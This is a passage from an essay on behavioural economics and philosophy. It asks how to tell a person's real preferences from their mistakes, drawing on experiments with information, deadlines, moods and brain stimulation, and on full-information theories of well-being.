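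Even a pure nudge would correct only some mistakes. A person who neglects a cost because it arrives in many small payments might go on neglecting it after seeing the total. Allcott and Taubinsky mention this as a bias their treatment might not remove. The informed choice would then still be biased, and identifying the remaining bias would require other evidence.

Asking the same people twice gave a much larger estimate of their mistake than market shares alone would have. Among people who were close to indifferent between the two packages, the information raised the average valuation of the fluorescent bulb by $2.11. A researcher who saw only market shares would have estimated the mistake at $0.94, the price cut that would have changed the shares as much as the information did. Allcott and Taubinsky also show mathematically that information could correct large mistakes in both directions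 while leaving market shares unchanged at every price, so group totals may not show what happened to each person, as with the 100 savers under time pressure.

In their second experiment, at a large home improvement store, informing shoppers had no statistically significant effect on what they bought. Allcott and Taubinsky rule out an effect larger than about 5 percentage points with 90 percent confidence. They suggest that uninformed shoppers could already find cost information in the store, or that shoppers had too much else to think about. If distraction was the reason, people responded differently to similar facts at home and in the store, so what a person would choose if informed depends on where she makes the choice.

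A later study, *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), allows for the possibility that information makes some people's choices worse. It tested fuel-economy labels on cars and health labels on sugary drinks. The labels reduced purchases of sugary drinks and of cars with poor fuel economy, but they may have made consumers worse off because they increased the variation in people's mistakes. Suppose two people each value a drink at $1 more than it is worth to them. A label leaves the first person's valuation alone and lowers the second's by $3. The average mistake shrinks from $1 too high to 50 cents too low, but the second person's mistake grows from $1 too high to $2 too low.

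This approach needs another measure of each person's true valuation, because researchers can't calculate a mistake until they have decided what the person should have chosen. It doesn't assume that a label moves everyone towards their true valuation.

### When a fact does more than correct a belief

A fact can also change what a person pays attention to. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) tested this with an experiment in which the researcher, not the participant, decided what each product feature was worth, so people's choices could be compared with the right answers. Participants reacted much more strongly to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature made them attend to it far more, even if they already knew the value and knew they had received the message at random. An earlier version, *Attention,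 Information, and Persuasion* (Conlon, 2024), reports that the message also distracted people from other features. As a result, correcting someone's excessive optimism about a feature could make them *more* likely to buy.

The same thing could happen to the employee. Suppose she thinks the pension earns 7 percent a year when it earns 5, but she gives the return only half the weight she would if she were thinking about it properly. The return then contributes 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 to the pension's appeal. A leaflet corrects the number and also draws her full attention to the return, so the contribution rises to 1 × 5 = 5. She is now more willing to save, even though she has learned that the pension earns less than she thought. A researcher who assumed that the leaflet had changed only her belief would conclude that she dislikes high returns.

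With a good enough simulation, researchers might correct the employee's belief without changing her attention. They would still have to decide whether half weight was too little. Conlon could answer that question because the experiment fixed what each feature was worth, but nobody has fixed what a pension's return is worth to her.

Bernheim describes a similar dispute, between two economists and their daughter, about a model in which people pick the option with the highest value of one function, s, among those with a high enough value of another, u. The first economist thinks s measures how noticeable an option is and u how good it is, so people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. The second thinks the reverse, so people take the best option that is noticeable enough. The daughter thinks both functions represent things people want and struggle to reconcile. If a leaflet raises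 s for the pension, the first economist will say it made the pension more noticeable, and the second will say it made the reader like the pension more, even if they agree about everything the reader does before and after seeing it.

Learning some information changes a person's tastes. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes a person who tries many good wines and develops a refined palate. He now knows more about wine, but he also wants expensive bottles that he would not have enjoyed enough before to justify the price. In another example, someone who has learned all the facts goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. Neither man was wrong before about how to get what he wanted. An observer who compared each man's choices before and after would see a person learn something and then choose differently, as with Norma.

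### What a fully informed self would want

Several philosophers have gone further than the economists and defined a person's good in terms of informed desires. Shemmer traces how these *full-information theories* developed, with each version meant to fix problems in the previous one.

| What is good for a person is what… | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| the person wants | People can want a strong drug because they don't know its long-term effects |
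| the person would want if they knew the relevant facts about it | They may not understand the facts, and some facts, such as how a film would affect them, may require experience |
| the person would want if they understood everything, had experienced every life open to them, and reasoned well about means | Someone with all that knowledge and experience may want things that do not suit the actual person |
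| the person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want | It is unclear how the informed self should adapt its own wishes to someone so different |

In 1979, Richard Brandt published an influential proposal to test desires by *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which the person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts at a suitable time. The desires that survive count as rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, objects that this confuses conditioning with reasoning. It argues that the procedure can distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but not rational desires from irrational ones. For example, a patient who pictures an operation vividly enough may stop wanting surgery he needs, although he has learned nothing new about it.

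David Velleman objected in 1988 that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that what they want can depend on which representation they use. Requiring an "ideally vivid" representation does not single one out. The employee could learn what retirement on a low income is like from a table of household budgets or from a film about an eighty-year-old who can't afford heating. Both could be accurate and complete, and she might want the cash after the table and the pension after the film. If she saw both, the order could matter too, because the first might shape how she understood the second.

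The best reply is to count only the desires that she would have after every accurate presentation, and to leave the rest undecided. A commenter on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of these theories, similarly suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for that person. The reply seems reasonable, and with a simulation, researchers could try many presentations on the same person. But it gives no answer when the presentation affects what she desires, and the employee's choice may well be one of those cases.

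Peter Railton's 1986 version, the last in the table, answers the objection that a fully informed self would be too different from the actual person. An uneducated labourer's informed self might have learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems, but this does not make difficult theorems good for the labourer. So Railton treats the informed self as an adviser and asks what it would want the labourer to want.

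Shemmer replies that the adviser needs some standard for adapting its wishes to the labourer. An informed self that wanted leisure for itself and hard work for him might be spiteful. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would rule this out, but benevolence means wanting what is good for the labourer, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer considers requiring advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, perhaps because someone he trusts could see the justification. The convert's recommendation of his new religion would not meet this requirement, since the facts don't require the religion. However, Shemmer argues that even the most defensible version of Railton's theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

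Another objection concerns how anyone could acquire the necessary experience. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is "unworkable". In Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, an informed self could try to learn what different lives are like in two ways. It could live them one after another, but its memories of the earlier lives would change how it experienced the later ones. Or it could forget each life before the next and recover all the memories at the end. Its judgements from within the different lives might then conflict, and it would need some way to weigh them.

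Forgetting would be easy with a simulated brain, because researchers could start the employee from the same moment twice, once with a pension and once without, and let both copies live to ninety. Each copy would experience only one old age, so neither could compare the two from experience. A third copy given both sets of memories could compare them, but her life would have been unlike either of theirs, and her preference might depend on how the researchers combined the memories.

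Sobel's critics reply that he demands too much precision. In Gwern's summary, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa argues that one can assess a life without adopting the point of view of the person living it. Gwern's own answer is that the informed self may sometimes make mistakes. This is awkward for a theory on which the informed self's verdict *makes* something good for a person, because there would be no independent fact for it to get wrong. One commenter notes that nobody has to live through both to know that a day spent reading a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. These replies work well when one option is clearly better, but they help less when each life would give the person different standards for judging it.

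Connie Rosati (1995) thought that such cases made the idea of a fully informed adviser incoherent. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains this with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, someone would normally already have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Choosing between two flavours of ice cream is different, because eating one does not give a person new tastes.

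Rosati also objected that people may not care what their informed selves want. For example, a woman might freely point out her friends' faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand how this feels to them, but if the woman has none, she may not care about its advice. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order it.

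Beaulieu (1997) answers that a person's motives already include ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, the adviser's wishes connect with something she cares about now. This is a good answer for her, but not for someone without such an ideal. As Shemmer notes, Rosati herself allowed that an informed standpoint could have authority over us if it addressed the concerns that made us seek it.

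Norlin replies that both objections count only against *full* information. A theory could instead be based on what someone would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. The employee can learn the pension's return and charges without becoming someone else, so Rosati's worry about changeable advisers does not arise. But this limit has to exclude some true and relevant information, such as what it is like to have lived through both retirements, because acquiring it would change her too much. Deciding how much change is too much requires a view about which of her present concerns should stay.

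### Correcting beliefs when the ends are fixed

Within such a limit, simulated information can be very informative. Suppose researchers know that the employee wants the highest lifetime income she can get, and that she takes the cash because she doesn't know her employer will double whatever she pays into the pension. If they correct only this belief and she switches, they have found a mistake about how to achieve her aim and can calculate what it cost her. They don't need a view about how much anyone should care about old age, because they started from her aim, just as Biechy and colleagues started from their gamblers' wish to win.

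If they don't know her aim, they learn less from the same switch. She may have wanted more income in old age all along, or she may hate turning down a bargain and have no interest in the pension itself. Telling her another fact, such as that the employer will also double the cash, could help to separate these explanations. If she goes back to the cash, the doubling probably mattered more to her than the pension did. But anyone who uses a test of this kind to find the aim behind a choice is assuming that the aim stays the same while the facts change.

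Bernheim himself doubts that people have a complete set of preferences to uncover. At one moment, he writes, he may be worried about money, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well he is doing. He weighs these things against one another only when he has to make a choice or answer a question, and the weights may depend on what he happens to notice. He therefore expects even well-informed choices to conflict at times, and the welfare criterion he developed with Antonio Rangel allows for this. Norma's choice still counts as a mistake on this view, as long as she prefers apples to pears whenever she thinks about it. The employee, however, may weigh security against spending afresh each time, with the balance depending on whether she has just read about inflation or about holidays. If so, correcting her beliefs about the pension will not reveal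 a settled view about how much to save, because she doesn't have one.

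## Removing time pressure

Even an employee who knows all the facts may choose differently in thirty seconds than in an hour. Researchers could give the simulated employee the same leaflet twice and change only the deadline, but to interpret the result they would need a model of how the extra time affects the choice. For quick choices between two options, psychologists often use the *drift-diffusion model*, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978.

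In this model, a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one option over the other. The total starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each option. It moves at a constant average rate, the *drift rate*, plus random noise. The person chooses an option as soon as the total reaches its boundary. Suppose cash is the lower boundary and the pension is the upper one. The employee's total moves up when she thinks about her grandmother's heating bills and down when she thinks about a holiday. If her thoughts favour the pension on average, the drift is upwards.

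Time pressure brings the boundaries closer together. She then needs less evidence and decides sooner, but noise and the starting point have more influence on what she picks. The probability that she chooses the pension is

P = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2vA/s²)),

where v is the drift rate, s is the amount of noise, A is the distance between the boundaries, z is the distance from the lower boundary to the starting point, and exp(x) means e to the power x.

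Suppose s is 1 and v is 0.5, so her drift favours the pension, but she starts only 30 percent of the way from cash to the pension.

| Distance between boundaries (A) | Starting point (z) | Average decision time | Chooses the pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 71% |
| 8 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 91% |

She usually takes the cash when the boundaries are 1 apart and the pension when they are 4 apart, although her drift and relative starting point are the same in both cases. She would choose the pension about 30 percent of the time if the boundaries were extremely close, which matches her relative starting point, and nearly always if they were extremely far apart.

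### Which parameter is the value

A natural interpretation is that the drift represents the employee's considered valuation and the starting point represents a prejudice. On this view, she wants the pension, but a short deadline stops her from overcoming an initial leaning towards cash.

But suppose a man who has given up drinking is offered a glass of wine. He starts near "refuse" because he made up his mind months ago, and the longer he looks at the glass, the more reasons he finds to accept. With the same numbers, he refuses 59 percent of the time when he has to answer quickly and 29 percent when he can think it over. Most people would say that his starting point expresses his values and that the drift is temptation. The same formula describes him and the employee, and nothing in it identifies either parameter as a value.

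*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* (Chen and Krajbich, 2018) defines a person's preference as the option they would choose given unlimited time. In the model, the drift always favours that option. This definition is reasonable for psychologists naming a model parameter, but as an account of values it would imply that the man wants the wine.

They also compare the starting point to a prior, which in statistics means what someone believes before seeing the evidence in a particular case. A prior can be well founded. If the employee has weighed cash against savings many times before, her starting point may reflect more thinking than she could do in an hour. Chen and Krajbich leave open whether starting points come from genes, upbringing, earlier decisions or the experimenter's instructions.

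### Experiments with deadlines and delays

Many of the experiments on time pressure are about generosity. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reports ten studies using economic games. In the main game, each member of a group of four received 40 units of money to keep or contribute to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each unit contributed gave every member half a unit, including the contributor. People who decided faster contributed more. In one study, the researchers told some participants to decide quickly and others to wait, and the hurried participants contributed more. Rand and colleagues proposed that people's intuitions favour cooperation.

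Twenty-one laboratories then repeated the key comparison for the *Registered Replication Report* (2017). Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.4 percentage points more than the delayed group, compared with 15.3 points more in the original study. But 65.9 percent of the hurried participants had missed their deadline. When the researchers included everyone, the hurried group contributed 0.4 points less than the delayed group, compared with 8.6 points more in the original study.

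Both results are consistent with time pressure having no effect. Suppose generous people decide quickly, stingy people decide slowly, and the deadline changes nobody's choice. Excluding everyone who missed the deadline would then leave mostly generous people in the hurried group, while the delayed group would still contain both kinds. Researchers could avoid this problem with simulated brains by running each one in both conditions.

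Individuals can change their choices even when the average effect is zero, as with the 100 savers who switched in both directions. Chen and Krajbich looked for such changes in 102 people, who each made 200 choices about dividing money with a stranger. In one choice, a participant could take 95 and leave the stranger 18, or take 85 and leave 21. Participants had unlimited time for 100 of the choices and two seconds each for another 50. For the remaining 50, they had to look at the options for ten seconds before answering.

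Time pressure made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. The ten-second delay made selfish people less selfish, but its effect on generous people was too small to be statistically reliable. If everyone had started midway between the boundaries, pressure should have made all their choices more random. Chen and Krajbich therefore estimated each person's starting point from the choices made without a time limit. Of the 56 people who were more selfish under pressure than after a delay, 40 started closer to the selfish option. Of the 46 who were more generous under pressure, 30 started closer to the generous one. Estimates from unhurried choices thus helped predict the effect of time pressure, which is good evidence that the starting point is more than a convenient way to fit the data.

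In this experiment, people tended to start closer to the option they generally preferred. For them, time pressure exaggerates a choice instead of reversing it, and it matters less whether the drift or the starting point counts as the value. The employee and the man who has given up drinking are harder cases because their starting points and drifts favor different options.

The exaggeration also depends on how the starting point moves when the boundaries do. In the worked example, it stays 30 percent of the way up, and if so, pressure can only make the option favoured by the drift less likely. Chen and Krajbich's simulations instead keep the starting point a fixed distance from the middle, so narrowing the boundaries puts it proportionally closer to one of them. If the employee's starting point stayed 0.2 below the middle, widening the boundaries from 1 to 4 would raise her chance of choosing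 the pension from 41 to 85 percent, instead of to 71 percent. To predict the effect of more time, researchers therefore have to assume what the deadline leaves unchanged, such as the starting point's relative position or its distance from the middle.

They also have to assume that the drift stays the same. Chen and Krajbich cite many studies in which time pressure narrowed the boundaries without affecting the drift. However, *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* attributes the effects of pressure to what people attend to. If a hurried person looks mainly at her own payoff, she accumulates different evidence, so the drift changes too. In that paper's first study, pressure reduced the share of generous choices from 41 to 37 percent on average, but this drop did not appear in either of two replications. Even in this simple model, then, a deadline may change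 more than the boundaries.

### What response times reveal

When researchers cannot change a deadline, they can still record how long each choice takes, but they cannot safely infer that the faster choices are the intuitive ones, as some have done. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows why. It reanalyses choices that 41 people made between $25 immediately and a larger amount later. Over all 216 choices per person, neither option was reliably faster. But in the 140 choices where waiting paid relatively little, people took the immediate money about a tenth of a second faster than they chose to wait. An experimenter who had used only those choices might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

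Krajbich and colleagues also repeated the game with the common pot, changing how much each group member received for every unit contributed, which Rand, Greene and Nowak had set at 0.5. The table shows the share of their money that the faster and slower halves of the 175 participants contributed.

| Return to each member per unit | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
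| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

Fast decisions were selfish when contributing was expensive and generous when it was cheap, though the difference in the middle row was not statistically significant. People decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them and slowly when the options are close, so a choice may be fast only because it was easy.

The same regularity gives the best argument that timing data can reveal preferences. In *Time Will Tell* (working paper 2018, final version 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer point out that we can't infer preferences from choice frequencies without assuming something about the noise in the choices. In their example, someone chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 units. Her attitude to risk varies from moment to moment, and she takes the certain money 60 percent of the time. Yet she values the gamble slightly more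 on average, because when she prefers it, she prefers it by a large margin.

Response times can expose such cases. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that the more strongly someone favours an option at a given moment, the faster they choose it, and that the same relationship between strength and speed holds for both options. They do not need to know its exact form. Let p be the share of choices that go to the pension, and let F_pension(t) and F_cash(t) be the shares of pension choices and cash choices made within time t. The employee prefers the pension on average if

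p · F_pension(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_cash(t) for every t.

The condition requires that, by any given time, she has chosen the pension at least as often as cash. Suppose she chooses the pension in 60 of 100 simulated runs. If all 40 cash choices come in the first five seconds and all the pension choices come later, the condition isn't met, and we can't use it to tell which she prefers, because her occasional wishes for cash may be much stronger than her usual preference for the pension. If the cash choices are as slow as the pension choices, the condition is met.

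This is an advance because it replaces an assumption about unobservable noise with something researchers can record. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition recovers the correct preference whenever the noise is symmetric, and also in drift-diffusion models that start midway between the boundaries. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) reports that the condition identified a preference in just over 60 percent of cases in data on snack choices.

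### Tests of the link between speed and preference

If speed reflects strength of preference, response times should help predict new choices. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested this in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, using two sets of repeated choices between gambles. If someone quickly picks gamble A over a reference gamble and slowly picks gamble B over the same one, they infer, roughly, that the person prefers A to B. This method correctly predicted 76 and 72 percent of new choices in the two datasets, compared with at most 60 and 59 percent for the standard methods. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers added an assumption about the noise and predicted how *often* people would choose each gamble.

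Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, studied choices between money now and money later. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices by each participant and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6 percent. Adding response times improved the predictions and made people look more patient than their choices alone suggested. Echenique and colleagues consider the new estimates more credible because the model predicts better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses data from the same experiment and reports that response times contain information about preferences that choices don't, even if the drift-diffusion model is only approximately true. The "true" preferences in the 2026 test were estimated from participants' choices, so the test shows that response times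 help to recover what a larger set of choices would indicate, which may still include people's biases.

Speed also depends on things other than preference. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people were slowest when the model predicted indifference, as the theory requires, but they also slowed down when the experimenter made the task harder to think through. A slow pension choice could mean that the employee was nearly indifferent or that the leaflet was badly written.

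A head start causes a more serious problem. In the worked example with boundaries 1 apart, the employee chooses cash 59 percent of the time, and by any given time she is more likely to have chosen cash than the pension. The condition therefore implies that she prefers cash, although her drift favours the pension. With boundaries 4 apart, she chooses the pension 71 percent of the time, but in the first unit of time she chooses cash in about 12 percent of runs and the pension in about 2 percent, so we cannot infer her preference from the condition. The proof for drift-diffusion models assumes a start midway between the boundaries, so it does not cover her. Her cash choices are quick partly because she starts near cash, but the method treats all of that speed as strength of preference. People who regard her starting point as a prejudice will say the method got her preference wrong, but those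 who regard it as a commitment may disagree.

Researchers can use timing data to separate the two influences, as Chen and Krajbich did when they estimated starting points. Benkert and colleagues show how to adjust the condition if people are known to choose one option faster at the same strength of preference. But the adjustment requires someone to decide how much of that extra speed not to count as evidence of preference.

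### Recovering preferences from two distorted choices

Benkert and colleagues propose another method that doesn't treat either of two conditions as correct. Suppose 100 employees get a form that enrols them in the pension unless they object, and 70 choose the pension. When the form instead pays them cash unless they object, 60 choose cash. Some people evidently choose whichever option is the default. Benkert and colleagues assume that the two forms influence an indifferent person equally strongly in opposite directions.

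Such a person would accept either default and take equally long both times, say eight seconds. Anyone who chooses the pension faster than that on the first form really wants it, and anyone who chooses cash faster than that on the second form really wants cash. Researchers can find the cut-off time because these two groups should add up to 100 people. If 55 people choose the pension within eight seconds on the first form and 45 choose cash within eight seconds on the second, then 55 prefer the pension and 15 follow the default.

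Benkert and colleagues tested the method on an existing experiment that included a neutral frame, and its predictions were close to the choices people made in that frame. This is encouraging if the neutral frame is a fair standard.

The method is harder to apply to deadlines because it would require assuming that thirty seconds pushes an indifferent employee towards cash just as strongly as an hour pushes her towards the pension. Someone who thinks an hour improves her judgement would reject that assumption, because they don't think the hour pushes her at all. Deadlines also distort response times, so Chen and Krajbich fitted their model only to choices without a time limit.

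### Whether more time is better

The case for trusting slower choices is strongest when a question has a right answer, but even then the evidence is mixed. In *Slower is not always better*, Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017) gave 391 people three short puzzles designed to have tempting wrong answers. The time people took was only weakly correlated with how many they got right, which suggests that taking longer is a weak sign of a good answer. The researchers did not assign people to think for longer, so extra time might still have helped those who rushed.

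Time pressure may make people more willing to wait for money, although the opposite is usually assumed. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a study by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure reduced people's special preference for immediate rewards. Hurried participants paid relatively more attention to the size of the payments than to when they would arrive. An employee who behaved like this would be more likely to choose a large pension if given thirty seconds to decide than if given an hour. The review calls the result striking but says there were too few studies of time pressure and patience to draw firm conclusions.

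People who are given more time to decide may also not use it. Chen and Krajbich suspect that many of their participants decided well before the ten seconds were over and then waited. A simulation could show whether the employee spent her hour comparing pensions or thinking about something else.

Removing time pressure could also provide some evidence about rationalisation. Suppose she spends the hour listing reasons to take the cash. If researchers removed those reasons one by one and she still took the cash every time, the reasons were probably excuses for a choice she had already made. If removing them changed her choice, they were influencing her. But the man who has given up drinking may also be influenced by the reasons he thinks of while looking at the glass, and he might still wish he had answered sooner.

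## Altering emotions and brain activity

The man who has given up drinking may refuse a glass of wine easily after a good dinner but struggle to refuse it after an argument, even with the same amount of time to answer. Researchers with a simulation of his brain could simulate both evenings, or keep the evening the same and reduce activity in the brain regions that help him refuse. The invariance assumption is less plausible for these interventions, because a mood or a craving changes what a person wants, at least for a while.

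### Hot and cold states

The economist George Loewenstein uses "hot" for states such as hunger, craving, anger and sexual arousal, and "cold" for their absence. He argues that people in either state misjudge what they will want in the other.

Fisher (2015), in *Value Estimation and Comparison in Multi-Attribute Choice*, measured the misjudgement in both directions. 101 students visited a laboratory twice, a few days apart. Before each visit they either fasted for four hours or ate a large snack. On both days they bid up to $4 for snacks that they would eat at the end of the second visit, knowing whether they would be hungry or full by then. One bid, drawn at random, was binding. The table gives approximate average bids, compared with those of students who were full when they bid and expected to be full when they ate.

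| | Will eat when full | Will eat when hungry |
|---|---|---|
| **Bids when full** | Baseline | 43 cents more |
| **Bids when hungry** | 20 cents more | 62 cents more |

Hunger at the time of eating made a snack worth 62 cents more. Full students anticipated only 43 cents of this, and hungry students who were going to eat when full still bid 20 cents too much. In 2003, Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin had proposed a simple formula for errors of this kind:

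forecast = (1 − k) × value in the future state + k × value in the present state.

Someone who forecasts perfectly has a k of 0, and someone who assumes their present tastes will last has a k of 1. On Fisher's figures, k is about 0.31 for the full students and 0.32 for the hungry ones.

Since the two errors are the same size, they give no reason to trust one state over the other. Fisher could call them errors because every snack had a known eating time, and a snack eaten on a full stomach should be valued as a full person would value it. A pension has no such moment, because the employee will live with her decision for decades, through good moods and bad ones. The formula therefore doesn't determine which mood's valuation she should be trying to forecast.

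The best-known experiment on hot states has more dramatic results but is weaker evidence. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, recruited 35 male students, 24 of whom answered the same questions on different days, once while sexually aroused and at least once while not. They answered on a scale from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). When they were aroused, their average answer to whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated rose from 53 to 77, and their answer to whether just kissing is frustrating rose from 41 to 69. Twelve of the men answered unaroused, then aroused, then unaroused again, and their last answers were statistically indistinguishable from their first. The experience had apparently not taught them to predict their aroused answers, though twelve people are too few to rule out a small change. All the questions were hypothetical. *Love on the Brain*, a later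 thesis, also found that arousal affected sexual decisions, but less than in the original study.

Ariely and Loewenstein also describe a 2002 study of people addicted to heroin. Those who had just received a maintenance dose of a substitute drug valued an extra dose, to be received a week later, about half as highly as those still waiting for their maintenance dose. If they were going to take the extra dose while craving it, the higher figure may well have been the better forecast of how much they would want it. But many of them might still have wanted the lower figure to guide their choices. So even a perfect forecast of what someone will want in a hot state doesn't settle how much that want should count.

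Asking people in a quiet moment which of their states reflects their values may not settle the matter, because they answer from a cold state. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that tired people attributed past behaviour mainly to bodily drives, while rested people underestimated those drives and looked for other explanations, whether the behaviour was their own or someone else's. A rested employee who looks back on a choice she made when exhausted may therefore underestimate how much her tiredness affected it, while a tired employee may attribute too much of a past choice to tiredness.

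Some cases seem easy. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (Skrynka and Vincent, 2019) reports that hungry people give less weight to later rewards, even when the rewards aren't food. If the simulated employee takes the cash before lunch and the pension after it, hardly anyone would say that lunch changed how much she values her old age. But suppose she has just visited her grandmother, who can't afford heating, and is now frightened of being poor. She picks the pension, and when researchers remove the fear, she picks the cash. The fear may have distorted her choice, or it may have been the only thing that made old age real enough for her to weigh it properly. The simulation shows that the fear changed her choice, just as it shows that lunch did, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

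### Accepting an offer while calling it unfair

Experimenters can also change a person's brain activity directly. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. Several minutes of slow pulses suppress activity in the area under the coil, and the effect lasts for a while afterward. This is less precise than intervening on a simulation, but it can separate things that normally occur together.

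Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006), in *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, used brain stimulation on people playing the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide 20 Swiss francs, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, although any offer is better than nothing. All 52 participants were responders, and they received offers of 10, 8, 6 or 4 francs. Before they played, 19 of them had fifteen minutes of stimulation over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control. Another 17 had it over the same region on the left, and 16 had fake stimulation.

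The participants whose right side had been suppressed accepted 44.7 percent of the 4-franc offers, compared with 14.7 percent in the left group and 9.3 percent in the fake group. Yet all three groups rated the offer equally unfair.

Before the experiment, it was plausible that this region holds back either an angry urge to reject a low offer or an urge to take the money. Suppressing the region should lead to more rejections in the first case and more acceptances in the second. Ordinary rejections fit both accounts, so watching people play would not have been enough to choose between them. The result favours the second account. The participants had not simply become keener on small sums, either. When a computer picked the offers at random, so that there was nobody to punish, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted 4 francs.

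The weakest part of the evidence is the unchanged fairness rating. Knoch and colleagues collected the ratings after the game, when the suppression may have been wearing off. They estimate that it lasts only about half as long as the stimulation, or seven to eight minutes in this study. Speitel, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2019), in *Functions of the right DLPFC and right TPJ in proposers and responders*, avoided this problem by using a weak electric current and collecting the ratings while it was still on. Of the 64 people they analysed, those whose right prefrontal cortex was inhibited accepted an average of 5.7 offers out of ten, compared with 4.2 in the fake condition, and again their fairness ratings did not change. In a punishment study covered in Neuroscience News' *Punishment Decisions Enabled by Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, stimulation similarly made people punish wrongdoers less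 but did not affect how much they blamed them.

Participants in Speitel and colleagues' experiment also made their own offers, and the current did not affect how much they kept. That is hard to explain if the region puts a person's sense of fairness into practice in general. In a game where people simply divide money with a partner, suppressing the cortex seems to have made them more generous, according to Neuroscience News' *Cortex Suppression Resolves Motivation Conflict in Favor of Prosociality*. A meta-analysis, *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?*, describes the evidence as mixed.

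### Whose side self-control is on

Patience shows a similar split and is closer to the employee's problem. In 2010, Figner, Knoch and colleagues reported in *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice* that suppressing the left lateral prefrontal cortex, but not the right, made people choose smaller immediate rewards more often. The participants were 52 college-aged men, according to Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*, and a typical choice was between $20 today and $30 in two weeks. Suppressing the left side made no real difference when both rewards were delayed, such as $20 in two weeks or $30 in four. It also didn't change how the men rated the value of the immediate and delayed rewards.

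Suppose researchers did this to the simulated employee, and she switched from the pension to the cash while still rating the pension as worth more. Her rating and her choice agreed before the intervention, but the switch shows that they don't both come from a single quantity in her brain. At least one influence on the choice does not affect the rating, and a decomposition that has to match her wiring must include it. The researchers would therefore learn something beyond what she does in every ordinary situation.

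Many people would say that the rating expresses her values and that the suppressed region normally helps her act on them. On this reading, the stimulation impaired her planner, and the responders who took 4 francs and called the offer unfair were too weak, for a few minutes, to stand by their principles.

The same findings also fit a less flattering view of self-control. Perhaps the employee grew up in a family that treated spending as shameful. She may have learned to rate saving highly the way people learn table manners, and she uses her prefrontal cortex to follow the rule. Suppressing that activity would then let her do what she has wanted all along. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is convinced that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but finds that he can't do it. Huck thinks this is weakness, but almost every reader admires him for it. If someone had strengthened his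 self-control, he would have acted on his stated judgement and turned Jim in.

A rating may also measure something other than the judgement behind the choice. Knoch and colleagues asked how fair the offers were, not whether a responder ought to reject them. Someone can consistently think that 4 francs out of 20 is an insult and still worth having, and a person who thinks both does not act against their own judgement by accepting. Asking responders afterwards whether they regretted accepting would help, but only if one already gives regret more authority than the choice.

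Neuroscientists disagree about whether this part of the brain restrains anything. Kapetaniou and Soutschek, in *Beyond impulse control*, argue that it builds up and updates the value of abstract future rewards. They note that patient people tend to have good working memory, which would help them keep a distant goal in mind, but don't do reliably better on laboratory tests of holding back a response, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If they are right, suppressing the region makes the future reward count for less while the person is choosing, so it is harder to say that the stimulation weakened only the person's ability to act on their values and not the values themselves. The unchanged ratings in Figner and colleagues' study are some evidence against this view, though it could still be right if judging a reward and choosing it use the value in different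 ways.

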